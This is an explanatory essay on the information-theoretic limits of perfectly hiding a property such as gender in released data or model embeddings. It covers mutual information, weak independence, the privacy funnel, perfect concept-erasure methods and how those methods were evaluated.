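# Hiding a Property from Every Possible Reader: What Information Theory Allows and What It Costs

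## What does it mean to hide a property from every reader?

Hiding a property means releasing data in a form from which nobody can work out a particular fact. Deleting the column that records the fact seldom achieves this, because the rest of the data usually correlates with it. *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a browser that shares a person's browsing history with a social media site to improve recommendations, but should first alter the history so that it doesn't reveal the person's politics. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an organisation that screens résumés by machine and doesn't want the candidate's gender to affect the result. *Perfect Privacy and Strong Stationary Times for Markovian Sources* (2026) discusses releasing genomic data while keeping private some parts that may correlate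 with a predisposition to disease.

Cryptographers call this goal perfect secrecy, information theorists call it perfect privacy, and computer-security researchers call it noninterference. Machine-learning researchers call it concept erasure, which means changing a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it turns a word or an image into) so that nobody can read a chosen property from them. The mathematics is largely the same in all four fields.

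The most ambitious version of the promise is a universal guarantee, which holds against every reader, whatever their method or computing power. A "reader" is any person or program that tries to infer something from what was released. Nobody can test every possible reader, so a universal guarantee has to come from a fact about the release itself.

### The property, the data and the release

A is the property to hide, such as a gender label or a secret bit. X is the original data, which correlates with A. Z is the release, which readers receive. All three are random variables, meaning that they take their values with certain probabilities. The joint distribution of A and X gives the probability of each combination of their values.

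A rule turns X into Z. It may be a fixed function, or it may be random, assigning to each value of X a set of probabilities for the possible outputs. The rule has access only to X. In the example of Asoodeh and colleagues, the browser has the user's history but no record of their politics. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* imposes the same restriction so that an erasure rule can also work on examples that nobody has labelled with A. The usual notation is A → X → Z, a "Markov chain", which means that any information Z carries about A comes through X, so once the value of X is fixed, Z does not depend on A.

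It is safest to assume that readers know the joint distribution and the rule, and lack only the particular values of A and X and the outcomes of any random draws. Claude Shannon made the corresponding assumption about codebreakers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He granted that it is pessimistic but thought it realistic in the long run, since one must expect an enemy to find out the system eventually.

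### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of A is

H(A) = Σ p(a) · log₂(1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of A. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is less of an open question.

The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once one has seen Z. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

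I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, illustrates both with a secret 32-bit number whose values are all equally likely. A program that publishes the last five binary digits leaves 27 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 5 bits. It is 32 bits if the program publishes the whole number and 0 bits if the program always prints zero.

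These are averages, which can mislead. In an example from Tulsiani's (2025) lecture notes, *Information and Coding Theory*, at least one of two bits is 1, and the three possible combinations are equally likely. The mutual information between the bits is only about a quarter of a bit, yet a third of the time the second bit is 0, and then the first is certainly 1.

Smith gives a more alarming example, in which the secret is a 64-bit number. One program publishes the number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. A second program always publishes the number's last nine binary digits. The first program leaks slightly less by mutual information (about 8.2 bits against 9), but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while a reader of the second program's output always has 55 bits left to guess.

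So a small positive number of bits is a weak basis for a promise, but zero bits means that A and Z are statistically independent. I(A;Z) is the average, over the possible outputs, of how far each output moves a reader's probabilities for A. No term in this average is negative, so it is zero only if no output that can occur moves those probabilities at all.

### Why independence defeats all readers at once

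Perfect hiding means that A and Z are independent, so that P(a|z) = P(a) for every value a and every possible output z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* writes this condition as I(Z;A) = 0. Shannon had used the same condition for ciphers. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the coded text does not change the probabilities that an interceptor assigns to the possible messages. The text then cannot affect what the interceptor does. Shannon argued that no weaker condition is enough, because if the probabilities change for some message and some key, the interceptor may act differently.

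In Shannon's setting, the sender and recipient share a random key, which the readers of Z don't have. In his smallest example, the message is "yes" or "no", and the key decides whether "yes" is sent as 0 or as 1. An interceptor sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the message was, while the recipient uses the key to recover it. In the present problem, the person the release is meant to be useful to may also be the person who must not learn A, so we cannot hide the useful information along with A.

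The step from "beliefs do not change" to "no method works" is the data-processing inequality. Suppose a reader computes something from Z, by any procedure at all, and call the result G. The chain is now A → X → Z → G, and the inequality states that

I(A;G) ≤ I(A;Z).

Tulsiani proves this in a few lines by counting in two ways the information that Z and G together carry about A. Since G comes from Z alone, it adds nothing about A to what Z already carries, so the pair carries exactly I(A;Z). The pair also carries I(A;G) plus whatever Z adds to G, which cannot be negative. Hence I(A;G) is at most I(A;Z), and if I(A;Z) is zero, so is I(A;G).

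Running time appears nowhere in this argument, and neither does the form of the computation. G could be the output of a simple threshold or of a neural network larger than any in existence. The inequality also covers anyone who edits the release and passes it on: nothing made from Z alone can leak more about A than Z does. (The argument needs the full class of readers. For restricted ones, such as those limited to linear methods, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that the analogous inequality can fail.)

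### Why it is not enough that guesses get no better

Independence is a stricter definition of success than the more obvious one, which is that no reader guesses A more accurately with the release than without it. The more obvious definition is easier to explain and test, but it can be much weaker when one value of A is far more common than the others.

Asoodeh and colleagues show this with a binary property and a noisy copy of it. For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are healthy and 100 are ill, and that the release reports each person's status correctly with probability 0.8. On average, the counts are as follows.

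| | Report "healthy" | Report "ill" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Ill | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Without the reports, the best strategy is to guess "healthy" for everyone, which is right 900 times. That is still the best strategy with the reports, because even among the 260 people whose report reads "ill", 180 are healthy and only 80 are ill. Accuracy therefore stays at 90%. Reports like these don't improve accuracy whenever the more common value's share is at least as large as the probability that a report is right.

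Beliefs, however, change a good deal. The probability that a given person is ill starts at 10%, then falls to under 3% after a "healthy" report or rises to 31% after an "ill" one. The mutual information between the report and the illness is about 0.10 bits, more than a fifth of the initial uncertainty of 0.47 bits. An insurer who rejects anyone with more than a 20% chance of illness would have accepted all 1,000 people before the release but would now reject 260.

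A release can depend on a secret without improving anyone's chance of guessing the secret or any deterministic function of it. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) observe that nobody's chance improves if one value of the secret keeps a probability of at least one half whatever the output, though the release and the secret may still be dependent. When all values of the property A are equally likely, unchanged accuracy does imply independence. When one value is much more common than the others, the release may leak substantial information about A even if the best possible classifier does no better than always naming the majority class.

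The insurer differs from the guesser only in what counts as a gain. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes readers by a "gain function" that sets the payoff of each possible action for each value of the secret, including penalties for wrong guesses. The paper cites a theorem that one release rule never leaks more than another, for any prior probabilities and any gain function, exactly when further processing of the second release could produce the first. If Z is independent of A, someone with only a blank page and a source of randomness could produce outputs with the same statistical relation to A as Z has. A reader who wants A, for whatever purpose, therefore gains no more from Z than from the blank page.

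### A worked example

Let X be one of four equally likely words, *king*, *actor*, *queen* and *actress*, and let A be the word's gender. The release merges the words into two pairs, each with one masculine and one feminine word.

| X (data) | A (property) | Z (release) |
|---|---|---|
| king | male | monarch |
| queen | female | monarch |
| actor | male | performer |
| actress | female | performer |

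The four words are equally likely, so H(X) = 2 bits. After seeing either "monarch" or "performer", a reader is left with two equally likely words, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. So I(Z;X) = 1 bit, and the release keeps half of the information about the word. The two genders are equally likely before the release and after either output, so H(A) and H(A|Z) are both 1 bit and I(Z;A) = 0.

If the rule had merged *king* with *actor* and *queen* with *actress*, the release would still have kept 1 bit about the word, but that bit would have been the gender. So the number of bits a rule discards does not by itself determine what it hides.

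The guarantee depends on the joint distribution as well as on the rule. Suppose *king* makes up 40% of the words and the other three 20% each. The prior probability of "male" is then 60%. After "monarch" it is 67%, and after "performer" it is 50%, so the same rule now leaks. But if nine words in ten are male, and kings are as common as actors and queens as common as actresses, the rule still works, because the probability of "male" is 90% before and after either output. The property is hidden when both groups, male and female words, produce each output at the same rate. This is Shannon's criterion for perfect secrecy, with groups in place of messages. It holds whatever a reader believes about how common the groups are, but the property can leak if the publisher is wrong about how common each word is within its group.

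### What a guarantee has to specify

Whether a property can stay hidden depends on three choices, and results that seem to contradict each other often differ in one of them.

The condition needed to hide a property depends on which readers it must be hidden from. If what readers see is statistically independent of the property, the property is hidden from all of them. Weaker conditions can be enough against readers who have limited time or use only linear methods.

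What readers already know also matters. Suppose two people each cast a yes-or-no vote by tossing a fair coin, and the release states only whether the votes agree. The release is independent of each vote on its own, but anyone who knows one vote can deduce the other. Tulsiani uses the same arithmetic to show that mutual information can rise from 0 bits to 1 once a further variable is known.

The remaining choice is what the release must still be useful for. Without such a requirement the problem is trivial, because a rule that always prints the same symbol, or prints random symbols without regard to X, hides everything but preserves none of the data. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) uses the data-processing inequality to show that a release independent of the whole data set carries no information about anything an analyst might infer from the data. The paper therefore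 requires the release to be independent of each individual record, but not of all the records jointly. The two-vote release achieves this.

The literature also measures usefulness in several ways. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses I(Z;X), the number of bits about the original data that survive. Asoodeh and colleagues use the probability of guessing X correctly from Z, and *Perfect Privacy and Strong Stationary Times for Markovian Sources* counts how many data points one can release. Another possible measure is accuracy on a particular task. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) has the least demanding requirement. It calls perfect privacy feasible for a given A and X if there is a release Z that depends on A only through X, is independent of A, and is not independent of X. The monarch-and-performer release meets all three conditions, but a blank page fails the last.

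## When can a property be hidden completely while something useful survives?

The monarch-and-performer release was easy to find because *king* and *actor* carry the same information about gender, and so do *queen* and *actress*. Most data have no such duplicates. Each value of X may give slightly different evidence about A, and then it isn't obvious that any non-blank release could be independent of A.

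When A and X each have finitely many values, the probabilities P(a|x) form a matrix, P(A|X), with a row for each value of A and a column for each value of X. A release can be independent of A but still informative about X if and only if the columns are linearly dependent, meaning that one can multiply them by numbers, not all zero, and add the results to get zero in every row.

### Where the condition comes from

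Suppose a reader sees the output z. The reader's probabilities for X change from P(x) to P(x|z), and we can call the difference the shift:

v(x) = P(x|z) − P(x).

Whatever z reveals about A comes through X, so P(a|z) = Σ P(a|x) · P(x|z), where the sum runs over the values of X. Before the release, in the same way, P(a) = Σ P(a|x) · P(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

P(a|z) − P(a) = Σ P(a|x) · v(x).

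Perfect hiding requires the left side to be zero for every a and every z. Each output can therefore shift the distribution of X only along directions that the matrix P(A|X) sends to zero, called its null space. If the columns are linearly independent, no nonzero shift is possible, and the release carries no information about X.

For the converse, suppose that the columns are dependent, and let v(x) be the numbers that make them add up to zero. Every column sums to 1, so the numbers v(x) sum to 0. Hence P(x) + εv(x) and P(x) − εv(x) are both proper probability distributions, provided ε is small enough that no probability becomes negative. The publisher can then release "+" or "−" according to the rule

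P(+|x) = ½ + ½ · ε · v(x)/P(x),

and "−" otherwise. A "+" shifts the reader's distribution of X by εv and a "−" shifts it by −εv. Neither affects A.

The test depends on P(A|X) but not on how common each value of X is. The original word release leaked gender once *king* made up 40% of the words and the other three 20% each. But P(A|X) has not changed, so some other release must work. Labeling a random quarter of the kings "performer" is enough, because masculine words then make up 60% of each output, as they do of the whole vocabulary.

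### Weak independence and principal inertia components

Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, prove the condition and credit its main ingredient to the information theorists Berger and Yeung, who called A "weakly independent" of X when the columns are dependent. Berger and Yeung weren't working on privacy. They were studying how two encoders should separately compress two correlated sources when, as *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem* describes it, the receiver must recover at least one of them without loss. They showed that weak independence always allows a two-valued Z that is correlated with X and independent of A. (Anyone who looks up the condition in Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, should note that the theorem there says "independent" where it needs "dependent".)

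*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) gives a second version of the condition, which also measures how close a table comes to meeting it. A function f assigns a number f(x) to each value of X. The groups defined by A will usually have different averages of f, and these differences account for some share of the variance of f. The largest principal inertia component is the largest share that any f can produce. The next component is the largest share among functions uncorrelated with that f, and so on. The components come from the matrix with entries P(a,x)/√(P(a)P(x)). Its largest singular value is always 1, and the squares of the others are the components.

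Suppose X has no more values than A. If the smallest component is zero, some function f varies with X but has the same average in every group. The publisher can release "+" with probability ½ + εf(x), and each group then produces "+" exactly half the time. This is the earlier construction, with f proportional to v(x)/P(x). Calmon and colleagues prove that the publisher can hide the property completely and still release something useful exactly when the smallest component is zero or X has more values than A. The conference paper *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Privacy* (Calmon et al., 2015) had already characterised when such releases exist. The condition is the same for any measure of leakage that is zero only under independence, so switching between such measures does not make the impossible cases possible.

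### Which data pass the test

If X has more values than A, the columns are always dependent, because there are more columns than rows. A property with two values can therefore always be hidden in data with three while some information survives. This covers most practical cases. For example, there are far more possible browsing histories than political parties. But this only guarantees that some information survives. Calmon and colleagues give a lower bound on how much, which can become arbitrarily small when some values of X are very rare.

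Hiding A is easiest when the data consist of A and an independent part W, because the publisher can release W alone. At the other extreme, the data X are a function of A, as when A is a person's exact age and X is their age bracket. Any information about the bracket is then also information about the age, so a release that hides the age completely can't keep any information about the bracket.

If A and X are correlated binary variables, a release also cannot hide A completely while revealing something about X. The matrix has two columns, each summing to 1, and such columns are linearly dependent only if they are equal, which would make A and X independent. A release about a binary X can only make one value more likely and the other less likely, and any such change also changes the probabilities of A. Asoodeh and colleagues point out that this holds whenever X is binary, however many values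 A has.

The health reports in the previous section are an example. Here X is the report, "healthy" or "ill", and A is the person's true condition. Nobody can release anything about the report that is independent of the condition. Two binary variables have only one principal inertia component, the square of their correlation, which is about 0.17 in this case. Releasing something about many people's reports jointly still can't hide their conditions perfectly, but it can leak less for each bit kept. For n independent people, Calmon and colleagues show that the smallest component is the nth power of the original, and that the best achievable ratio of bits leaked to bits kept is no larger than that. For five people, this upper bound is about 0.0001. However, the best ratio may be achievable only with releases that carry very little information.

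### Finding the best release

The two-symbol constructions prove that an informative release exists, but they may waste most of what could survive. In *On Perfect Privacy*, Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the release that keeps the most information. Their example has a property with two values and data with four:

| Value of X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
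| P(A=1 given x) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| P(A=2 given x) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The overall probability that A = 1 is 0.4625. No two columns are equal, and trying every way of merging the four values into groups shows that none hides A, so the rule has to be random. The closest merger groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which gives probabilities of about 0.467 and 0.45.

An output z is permissible if its distribution P(x|z) keeps the probability of A = 1 at 0.4625. The permissible distributions form a flat-sided region, in this case a polygon. The publisher wants to maximize I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), and since H(X) is fixed, this means minimizing H(X|Z), the average entropy of P(x|z). Entropy is strictly concave, so the publisher can lower this average by splitting any output that isn't at a corner of the region into outputs that are. The publisher therefore needs to consider only the corners,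 and there are finitely many of them.

Each corner mixes two values of X. The probability that A = 1 is below 0.4625 for one of them (value 1 or 4) and above it for the other (value 2 or 3). Values 1 and 2 must be mixed in proportions 0.675 and 0.325, since 0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625. The proportions for the other three corners are calculated the same way.

| Corner | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Entropy (bits) | Best weight |
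|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.698 |
| Second | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0 | 0.696 | 0.154 |
| Third | 0 | 0.15625 | 0 | 0.84375 | 0.625 | 0.148 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.954 | 0 |

It remains to decide how often to use each corner. The weights cannot be negative, and the weighted average of the corners must equal the original distribution of X. Subject to this, the publisher minimises the weighted average of the entropies. Both the target and the constraints are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve routinely. The best weights are in the last column. By Bayes' rule they translate into the following release:

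| | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.093 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The publisher always sends 3 to the second output and 4 to the third. It nearly always sends 1 and 2 to the first output, but sends them to the second and third often enough to restore the right balance of A in those outputs.

X has 1.75 bits of entropy. After the release, an average of 0.835 bits of uncertainty about X remains, so the release conveys about 0.915 bits about X and none about A. No rule that hides A completely, even one with access to A, can convey more than H(X|A), which is about 1.62 bits here. (The published figures for this example are 0.9063 bits and a ceiling of 1.3061, but the tables above give 0.915 and 1.62.) The release hides only A, so a reader may still learn a good deal about other properties of X. Its maximal leakage,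 which measures the worst case over everything a reader might want to know about X, is about 1.56 bits.

The same corners work for other measures of usefulness. If the recipient wants to guess X, the best weights happen to be the same, and the chance of a wrong guess falls from 50% to about 28%. If the values 1 to 4 are quantities and the recipient wants a small squared error, the best release uses the first, third and fourth corners. This release cuts the error from 1.11 to 0.24 but keeps only about 0.85 bits. The best choice among perfectly hiding releases therefore depends on what the recipient needs. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* also gives an algorithm for building an optimal release that hides each individual record in a data set.

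### Continuous data

With infinitely many values, we can no longer tell by counting them whether anything useful can survive. *On Perfect Privacy* considers two numbers, A and X, that are jointly Gaussian, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they are related linearly apart from Gaussian noise. If A and X are correlated at all, a rule with access only to X can hide A completely only by removing all information about X.

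The proof resembles the finite one. For any given x, the distribution of A is a Gaussian of fixed width whose centre shifts in proportion to x. A reader who has seen z therefore assigns to A a mixture of these Gaussians, weighted by P(x|z). This mixture is a blurred copy of the reader's distribution of X. Gaussian blurring multiplies each frequency in the Fourier transform by a factor that is never zero, so it is reversible in principle, and two different distributions of X can't produce the same distribution of A. So if no output changes the distribution of A, no output changes the distribution of X either.

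A rule that also has access to A can do better. X can be written as a multiple of A plus noise N that is independent of A. The rule subtracts the multiple of A, which a publisher who has only X can't do, and releases N. The released N carries no information about A and −log₂|ρ| bits about X, where ρ is the correlation between X and A. That is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when ρ is 0.9.

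The impossibility applies only to hiding all of A. If the publisher needs to hide only whether A is above average, the property has two values, and sorting X into three ranges returns the problem to the finite case, which always has a solution. The release will still reveal something about A's exact value.

A property can also be hidden completely in some continuous data while useful information survives. *On Perfect Privacy* gives another example, in which X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for one value of A and between 0 and 2 for the other. The publisher can drop the whole-number part of X, so that 0.37 and 1.37 both become 0.37. The remaining fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 for both values of A, so it reveals nothing about A. Reporting only which of M equally likely intervals contains the fraction keeps log₂ M bits about X, and M can be as large as the publisher likes.

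Hiding a property is also much easier with Gaussian vectors than with single Gaussian numbers. Suppose two thermometers each report the true temperature A plus independent Gaussian errors. The impossibility result applies to either reading alone, but the difference between them contains only the errors, so it is independent of A. In general, if A and a list of measurements X are jointly Gaussian, any linear combination of the measurements that is uncorrelated with A is also independent of it. If A consists of k numbers and X of d, at least d − k linearly independent combinations have this property when d is larger than k. This requires A and X to be jointly Gaussian. For example, if A is symmetric around zero, A² is uncorrelated with A but reveals its size exactly.

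### When the distribution is only an estimate

All these conditions assume that the publisher knows the joint distribution of A and X, but publishers usually estimate it from a sample. If X has no more values than A, exact dependence among the columns is a coincidence that an arbitrarily small error in one entry can destroy, so no finite sample can confirm it. The smallest principal inertia component is more informative than a yes-or-no test, because a value near zero means some release leaks very little for each bit it keeps.

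If X has more values than A, a perfectly hiding release exists, but a publisher with inaccurate probabilities may choose a release that leaks. Suppose that in the four-value example the true probability of A = 1 given x = 1 is 0.35 instead of 0.3. The overall probability of A = 1 is then 0.4875, but it becomes about 0.496, 0.472 or 0.463 once a reader sees one of the three outputs. The leak is only about 0.0005 bits, which may well be tolerable, but the release is no longer guaranteed to hide A from every possible reader. Checking for leaks this small takes a lot of data. Asoodeh and Calmon cite an estimation error for mutual information that shrinks in proportion to log n/√n with n samples, so reducing it tenfold takes more than a hundred times as many samples. The problem is worse for data such as browsing histories, since most histories occur only once and the publisher has almost no direct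 evidence about their columns.

A cautious publisher can require the release to hide A under every table that seems plausible. The allowed shifts must then lie in the null space of every such table, which leaves fewer directions. In the four-value example, suppose the publisher trusts every entry except those for x = 1. To hide A whatever those entries are, the publisher must ensure that no output changes the probability of x = 1, which leaves only one direction. The best release along it keeps about 0.26 bits, compared with 0.915 when the publisher trusts the whole table.

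## How much information must be given up?

A release that hides A completely can carry at most H(X|A) bits about the data, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Since H(X) − H(X|A) = I(A;X), the publisher must give up at least as many bits as the data reveal about the property. In the word example this minimum is 1 bit out of 2, and the monarch-and-performer release achieves it. Other data require giving up more than the minimum, and the additional loss depends partly on whether the rule that produces the release can use A as well as X.

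### The ceiling

One can count the information that Z carries about the pair (A, X) in two ways, starting with either variable:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

If the rule has access only to X, then Z says nothing more about A once X is known, so I(Z;A|X) = 0. If the release hides A, then I(Z;A) = 0 too. This leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A),

because nothing can reveal more about X than there is to know. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* adds that the two sides are equal exactly when H(X|Z,A) = 0, meaning that anyone who learned both the release and the property could reconstruct the data. For example, "monarch" and "female" together give *queen*. A rule that sees A faces the same ceiling, since I(Z;A|X) may then be positive, which can only lower I(Z;X).

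There is also an upper limit on how much information must be given up. In the four-value example of the previous section, every corner mixed two values of X, so a reader who saw the release was never left with more than 1 bit of uncertainty about X. In general, a corner mixes at most as many values as the rank of the matrix P(A|X), which is at most the number of values of A. Zamani and Skoglund (2024) report in *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* that Rassouli and Gündüz used this to show that the best hiding release keeps at least H(X) − log₂(rank) bits. So hiding a property with two values never requires giving up more than 1 bit, and hiding one with eight values never requires giving up more than 3, even if the release is generated from X alone.

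The number of bits doesn't show which information survives, even when the loss sounds small. Suppose the publisher merges *king* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen*. This release also hides gender and keeps 1 bit, so by the measure I(Z;X) it is exactly as good as monarch-and-performer. But nobody can tell from it whether the word refers to royalty or to the theatre.

### The privacy funnel

A publisher who needs more than the ceiling allows has to accept some leakage. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, defined the privacy funnel as the least leakage compatible with a required utility u:

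ε(u) = min I(A;Z), over all rules with access only to X for which I(X;Z) ≥ u.

The name is a play on the information bottleneck, an older compression method with the opposite aim of keeping information about A and discarding the rest of X.

There is no general formula for ε(u), but Calmon and colleagues prove that

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X)/H(X).

The lower bound follows from the identity above, since I(A;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|A) ≥ u − H(X|A). Each bit of utility beyond the ceiling therefore adds at least one bit to the lower bound on leakage.

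For the upper bound, suppose the publisher releases X with probability λ and a blank page otherwise, choosing between them without looking at X. The release then carries λ·H(X) bits about the data and λ·I(A;X) bits about the property. Setting λ = u/H(X) gives the required utility and the stated leakage. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes this upper bound as the minimum leakage, but it is only the leakage of this simple rule, and other rules may leak less.

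Two cases from the previous section show that both bounds can be achieved. If X consists of A and an independent part W, releasing W alone some of the time and all of X the rest of the time achieves the lower bound. If X is a function of A, the upper bound is exact.

Most data fall in between. In the four-value example, H(X) is 1.75 bits, the ceiling is 1.62 bits, and I(A;X) is about 0.128 bits. Suppose the recipient needs 1.4 bits, which is below the ceiling but above the 0.915 bits that the best perfectly hiding release can provide.

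| Rule | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|
| Release X 80% of the time, otherwise a blank page | 0.103 |
| Merge values 2 and 4, release the others unchanged | 0.086 |
| Release X 58% of the time, otherwise the best perfectly hiding release | 0.075 |
| Lower bound | 0 |

A greedy algorithm by Makhdoumi and colleagues produces the merger in the second row. It starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as enough utility remains. They chose this method because the requirement I(X;Z) ≥ u makes the optimisation non-convex, so standard solvers may stop at a solution that is only locally best. The greedy algorithm may also stop at such a solution, and it never randomises, so it cannot produce releases like the one in the third row.

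Makhdoumi and colleagues consider a reader who chooses beliefs about A to minimise an expected loss, where the loss never exceeds L in absolute value. Seeing the release lowers the reader's expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(A;Z), with the information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). This bound holds for every bounded loss function, but the square root makes it weak when the leakage is small. At 0.01 bits, the bound is still about 0.24L.

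### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proposes a way to build releases that hide A perfectly when each value of X occurs in only one group. The rule can then treat each group separately, and it hides A if the outputs have the same distribution in every group. The paper calls this distribution Q.

The ceiling is easy to reach when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other. Suppose 70% of masculine words are *king* and 30% are *actor*, while 70% of feminine words are *actress* and 30% are *queen*. A rule can send *king* and *actress* to one output and *actor* and *queen* to the other. Both groups then produce the first output 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so the release hides gender. Within each group, each output comes from only one word, so the release and the gender together determine the word, and the rule reaches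 the ceiling.

If *queen* and *actress* instead each make up half of the feminine words, no one-to-one matching works, because the masculine words are still split 70/30. The paper uses minimum-entropy coupling for such cases. A coupling of a group's distribution P with Q is a joint table whose row totals are P and whose column totals are Q. The information it preserves within the group is H(P) + H(Q) − H(table), so the best coupling is the one with the least entropy. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, a simple greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

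The publisher must also choose Q. The paper tries each group's own distribution and searches for a better one with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the candidates tried so far and uses it to pick the next. If the two groups are equally common and Q is the 50/50 split of the feminine words, the best coupling sends *king* to one output five times in seven and otherwise to the other, where it always sends *actor*. This keeps about 0.70 bits, compared with a ceiling of 0.94.

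According to the paper, no rule can reach the ceiling when the groups' distributions differ in this way. But its argument covers only rules without randomness, and the following random rule does reach it:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 5/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| actor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| actress | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Both groups produce the three outputs 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. Each output can come from only one masculine and one feminine word, so the output and the gender together determine the word.

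The same method works for any groups that don't overlap. Draw a line of length 1 for each group and divide it into segments, one for each value, with length equal to that value's probability within the group. Then cut every line wherever any line has a boundary. This gives every line the same pieces, which are the outputs. The rule sends each value to one of the pieces of its segment, with probability proportional to the piece's length. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, prove that a release can reach the ceiling whenever A is a function of X, which means that the groups don't overlap. So the best Q is easy to find in this case, provided that the release may have more outputs than a group has values.

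### The experiments

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares its method with five others. INLP and LEACE protect a property only against linear readers, while FaRM and KRaM train an erasure function to resist more general readers. The fifth, DCA, tries to solve the privacy funnel numerically.

For the synthetic tests, the researchers chose a finite set of points in three-dimensional space for each of two groups and drew 10,000 examples per group. To estimate leakage and utility, they trained classifiers to predict the group and the original point from the release. INLP, LEACE and DCA kept much of the information but leaked a lot about the group. FaRM and KRaM leaked little but lost most of the information. The perfect erasure functions leaked nothing. They reached the ceiling when the groups' distributions matched but fell short when the distributions differed, and Bayesian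 optimisation helped only slightly. The paper calls this shortfall expected, but because the groups didn't overlap, it was due to the method rather than the data.

The researchers also tried to remove gender from GloVe embeddings, an older set of word vectors, and religion from embeddings of online comments. The comment embeddings, which the paper calls GPT-4 representations, come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and have 3,072 dimensions. In both tests, the researchers measured utility by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original vector from the altered one. The new method leaked considerably less than all its competitors, with utility similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and DCA. When the researchers used the altered comment embeddings to predict how toxic a comment was, the predictions depended less on religion than with the other methods, and accuracy barely fell.

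The synthetic tests are a fair check of the theory because the researchers knew the distributions exactly. The tests on real embeddings cannot show that the hiding was perfect, because the researchers had to estimate the distributions from a limited number of high-dimensional vectors, and a classifier that fails to find the property gives only a lower bound on leakage.

### What if the groups overlap?

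The first of the method's two assumptions about the data is that X has finitely many values. The paper's justification is that English has finitely many words. This is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary, but less reasonable for comments or résumés, where almost every new example is one the publisher has never seen. If a sample contains 1,000 different vectors from each of two groups, all equally weighted, any random pairing between the groups hides the property within the sample, but the pairing has no entry for a new vector.

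The other assumption is that the groups never overlap, which makes A a function of X. A rule given only X can then determine the property and apply the map for that group. This is realistic for *king* and *queen*, but not for a word like *doctor* or a résumé that either a man or a woman could have written. If X doesn't determine the group, the rule will sometimes apply the wrong map, and the groups may no longer produce the outputs at the same rates.

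Overlap can also make the ceiling unattainable. Let A be a fair coin toss and let X be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Knowing A leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X, which is the ceiling. But because X has only two values and is correlated with A, a rule that uses only X must discard all information about X to hide A.

### Rules that see the property

A publisher who has recorded A can do better. The construction with the divided lines still works when groups overlap, as long as the rule takes A as an input and uses the line for that group. For any A and X, there is therefore a Z that is independent of A and that, together with A, determines X. This result is the functional representation lemma, which information theorists have used since early work on broadcast channels.

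For such a Z, the identity at the start of this section becomes

I(Z;X) = H(X|A) − I(A;Z|X).

The shortfall from the ceiling is what the release would reveal about A to someone who already knew X. It cannot exceed H(A|X), the uncertainty about A that remains once X is known. If X determines A, the shortfall is zero, which proves the result of Zamani and colleagues for non-overlapping groups. If A has two values, the shortfall is at most 1 bit.

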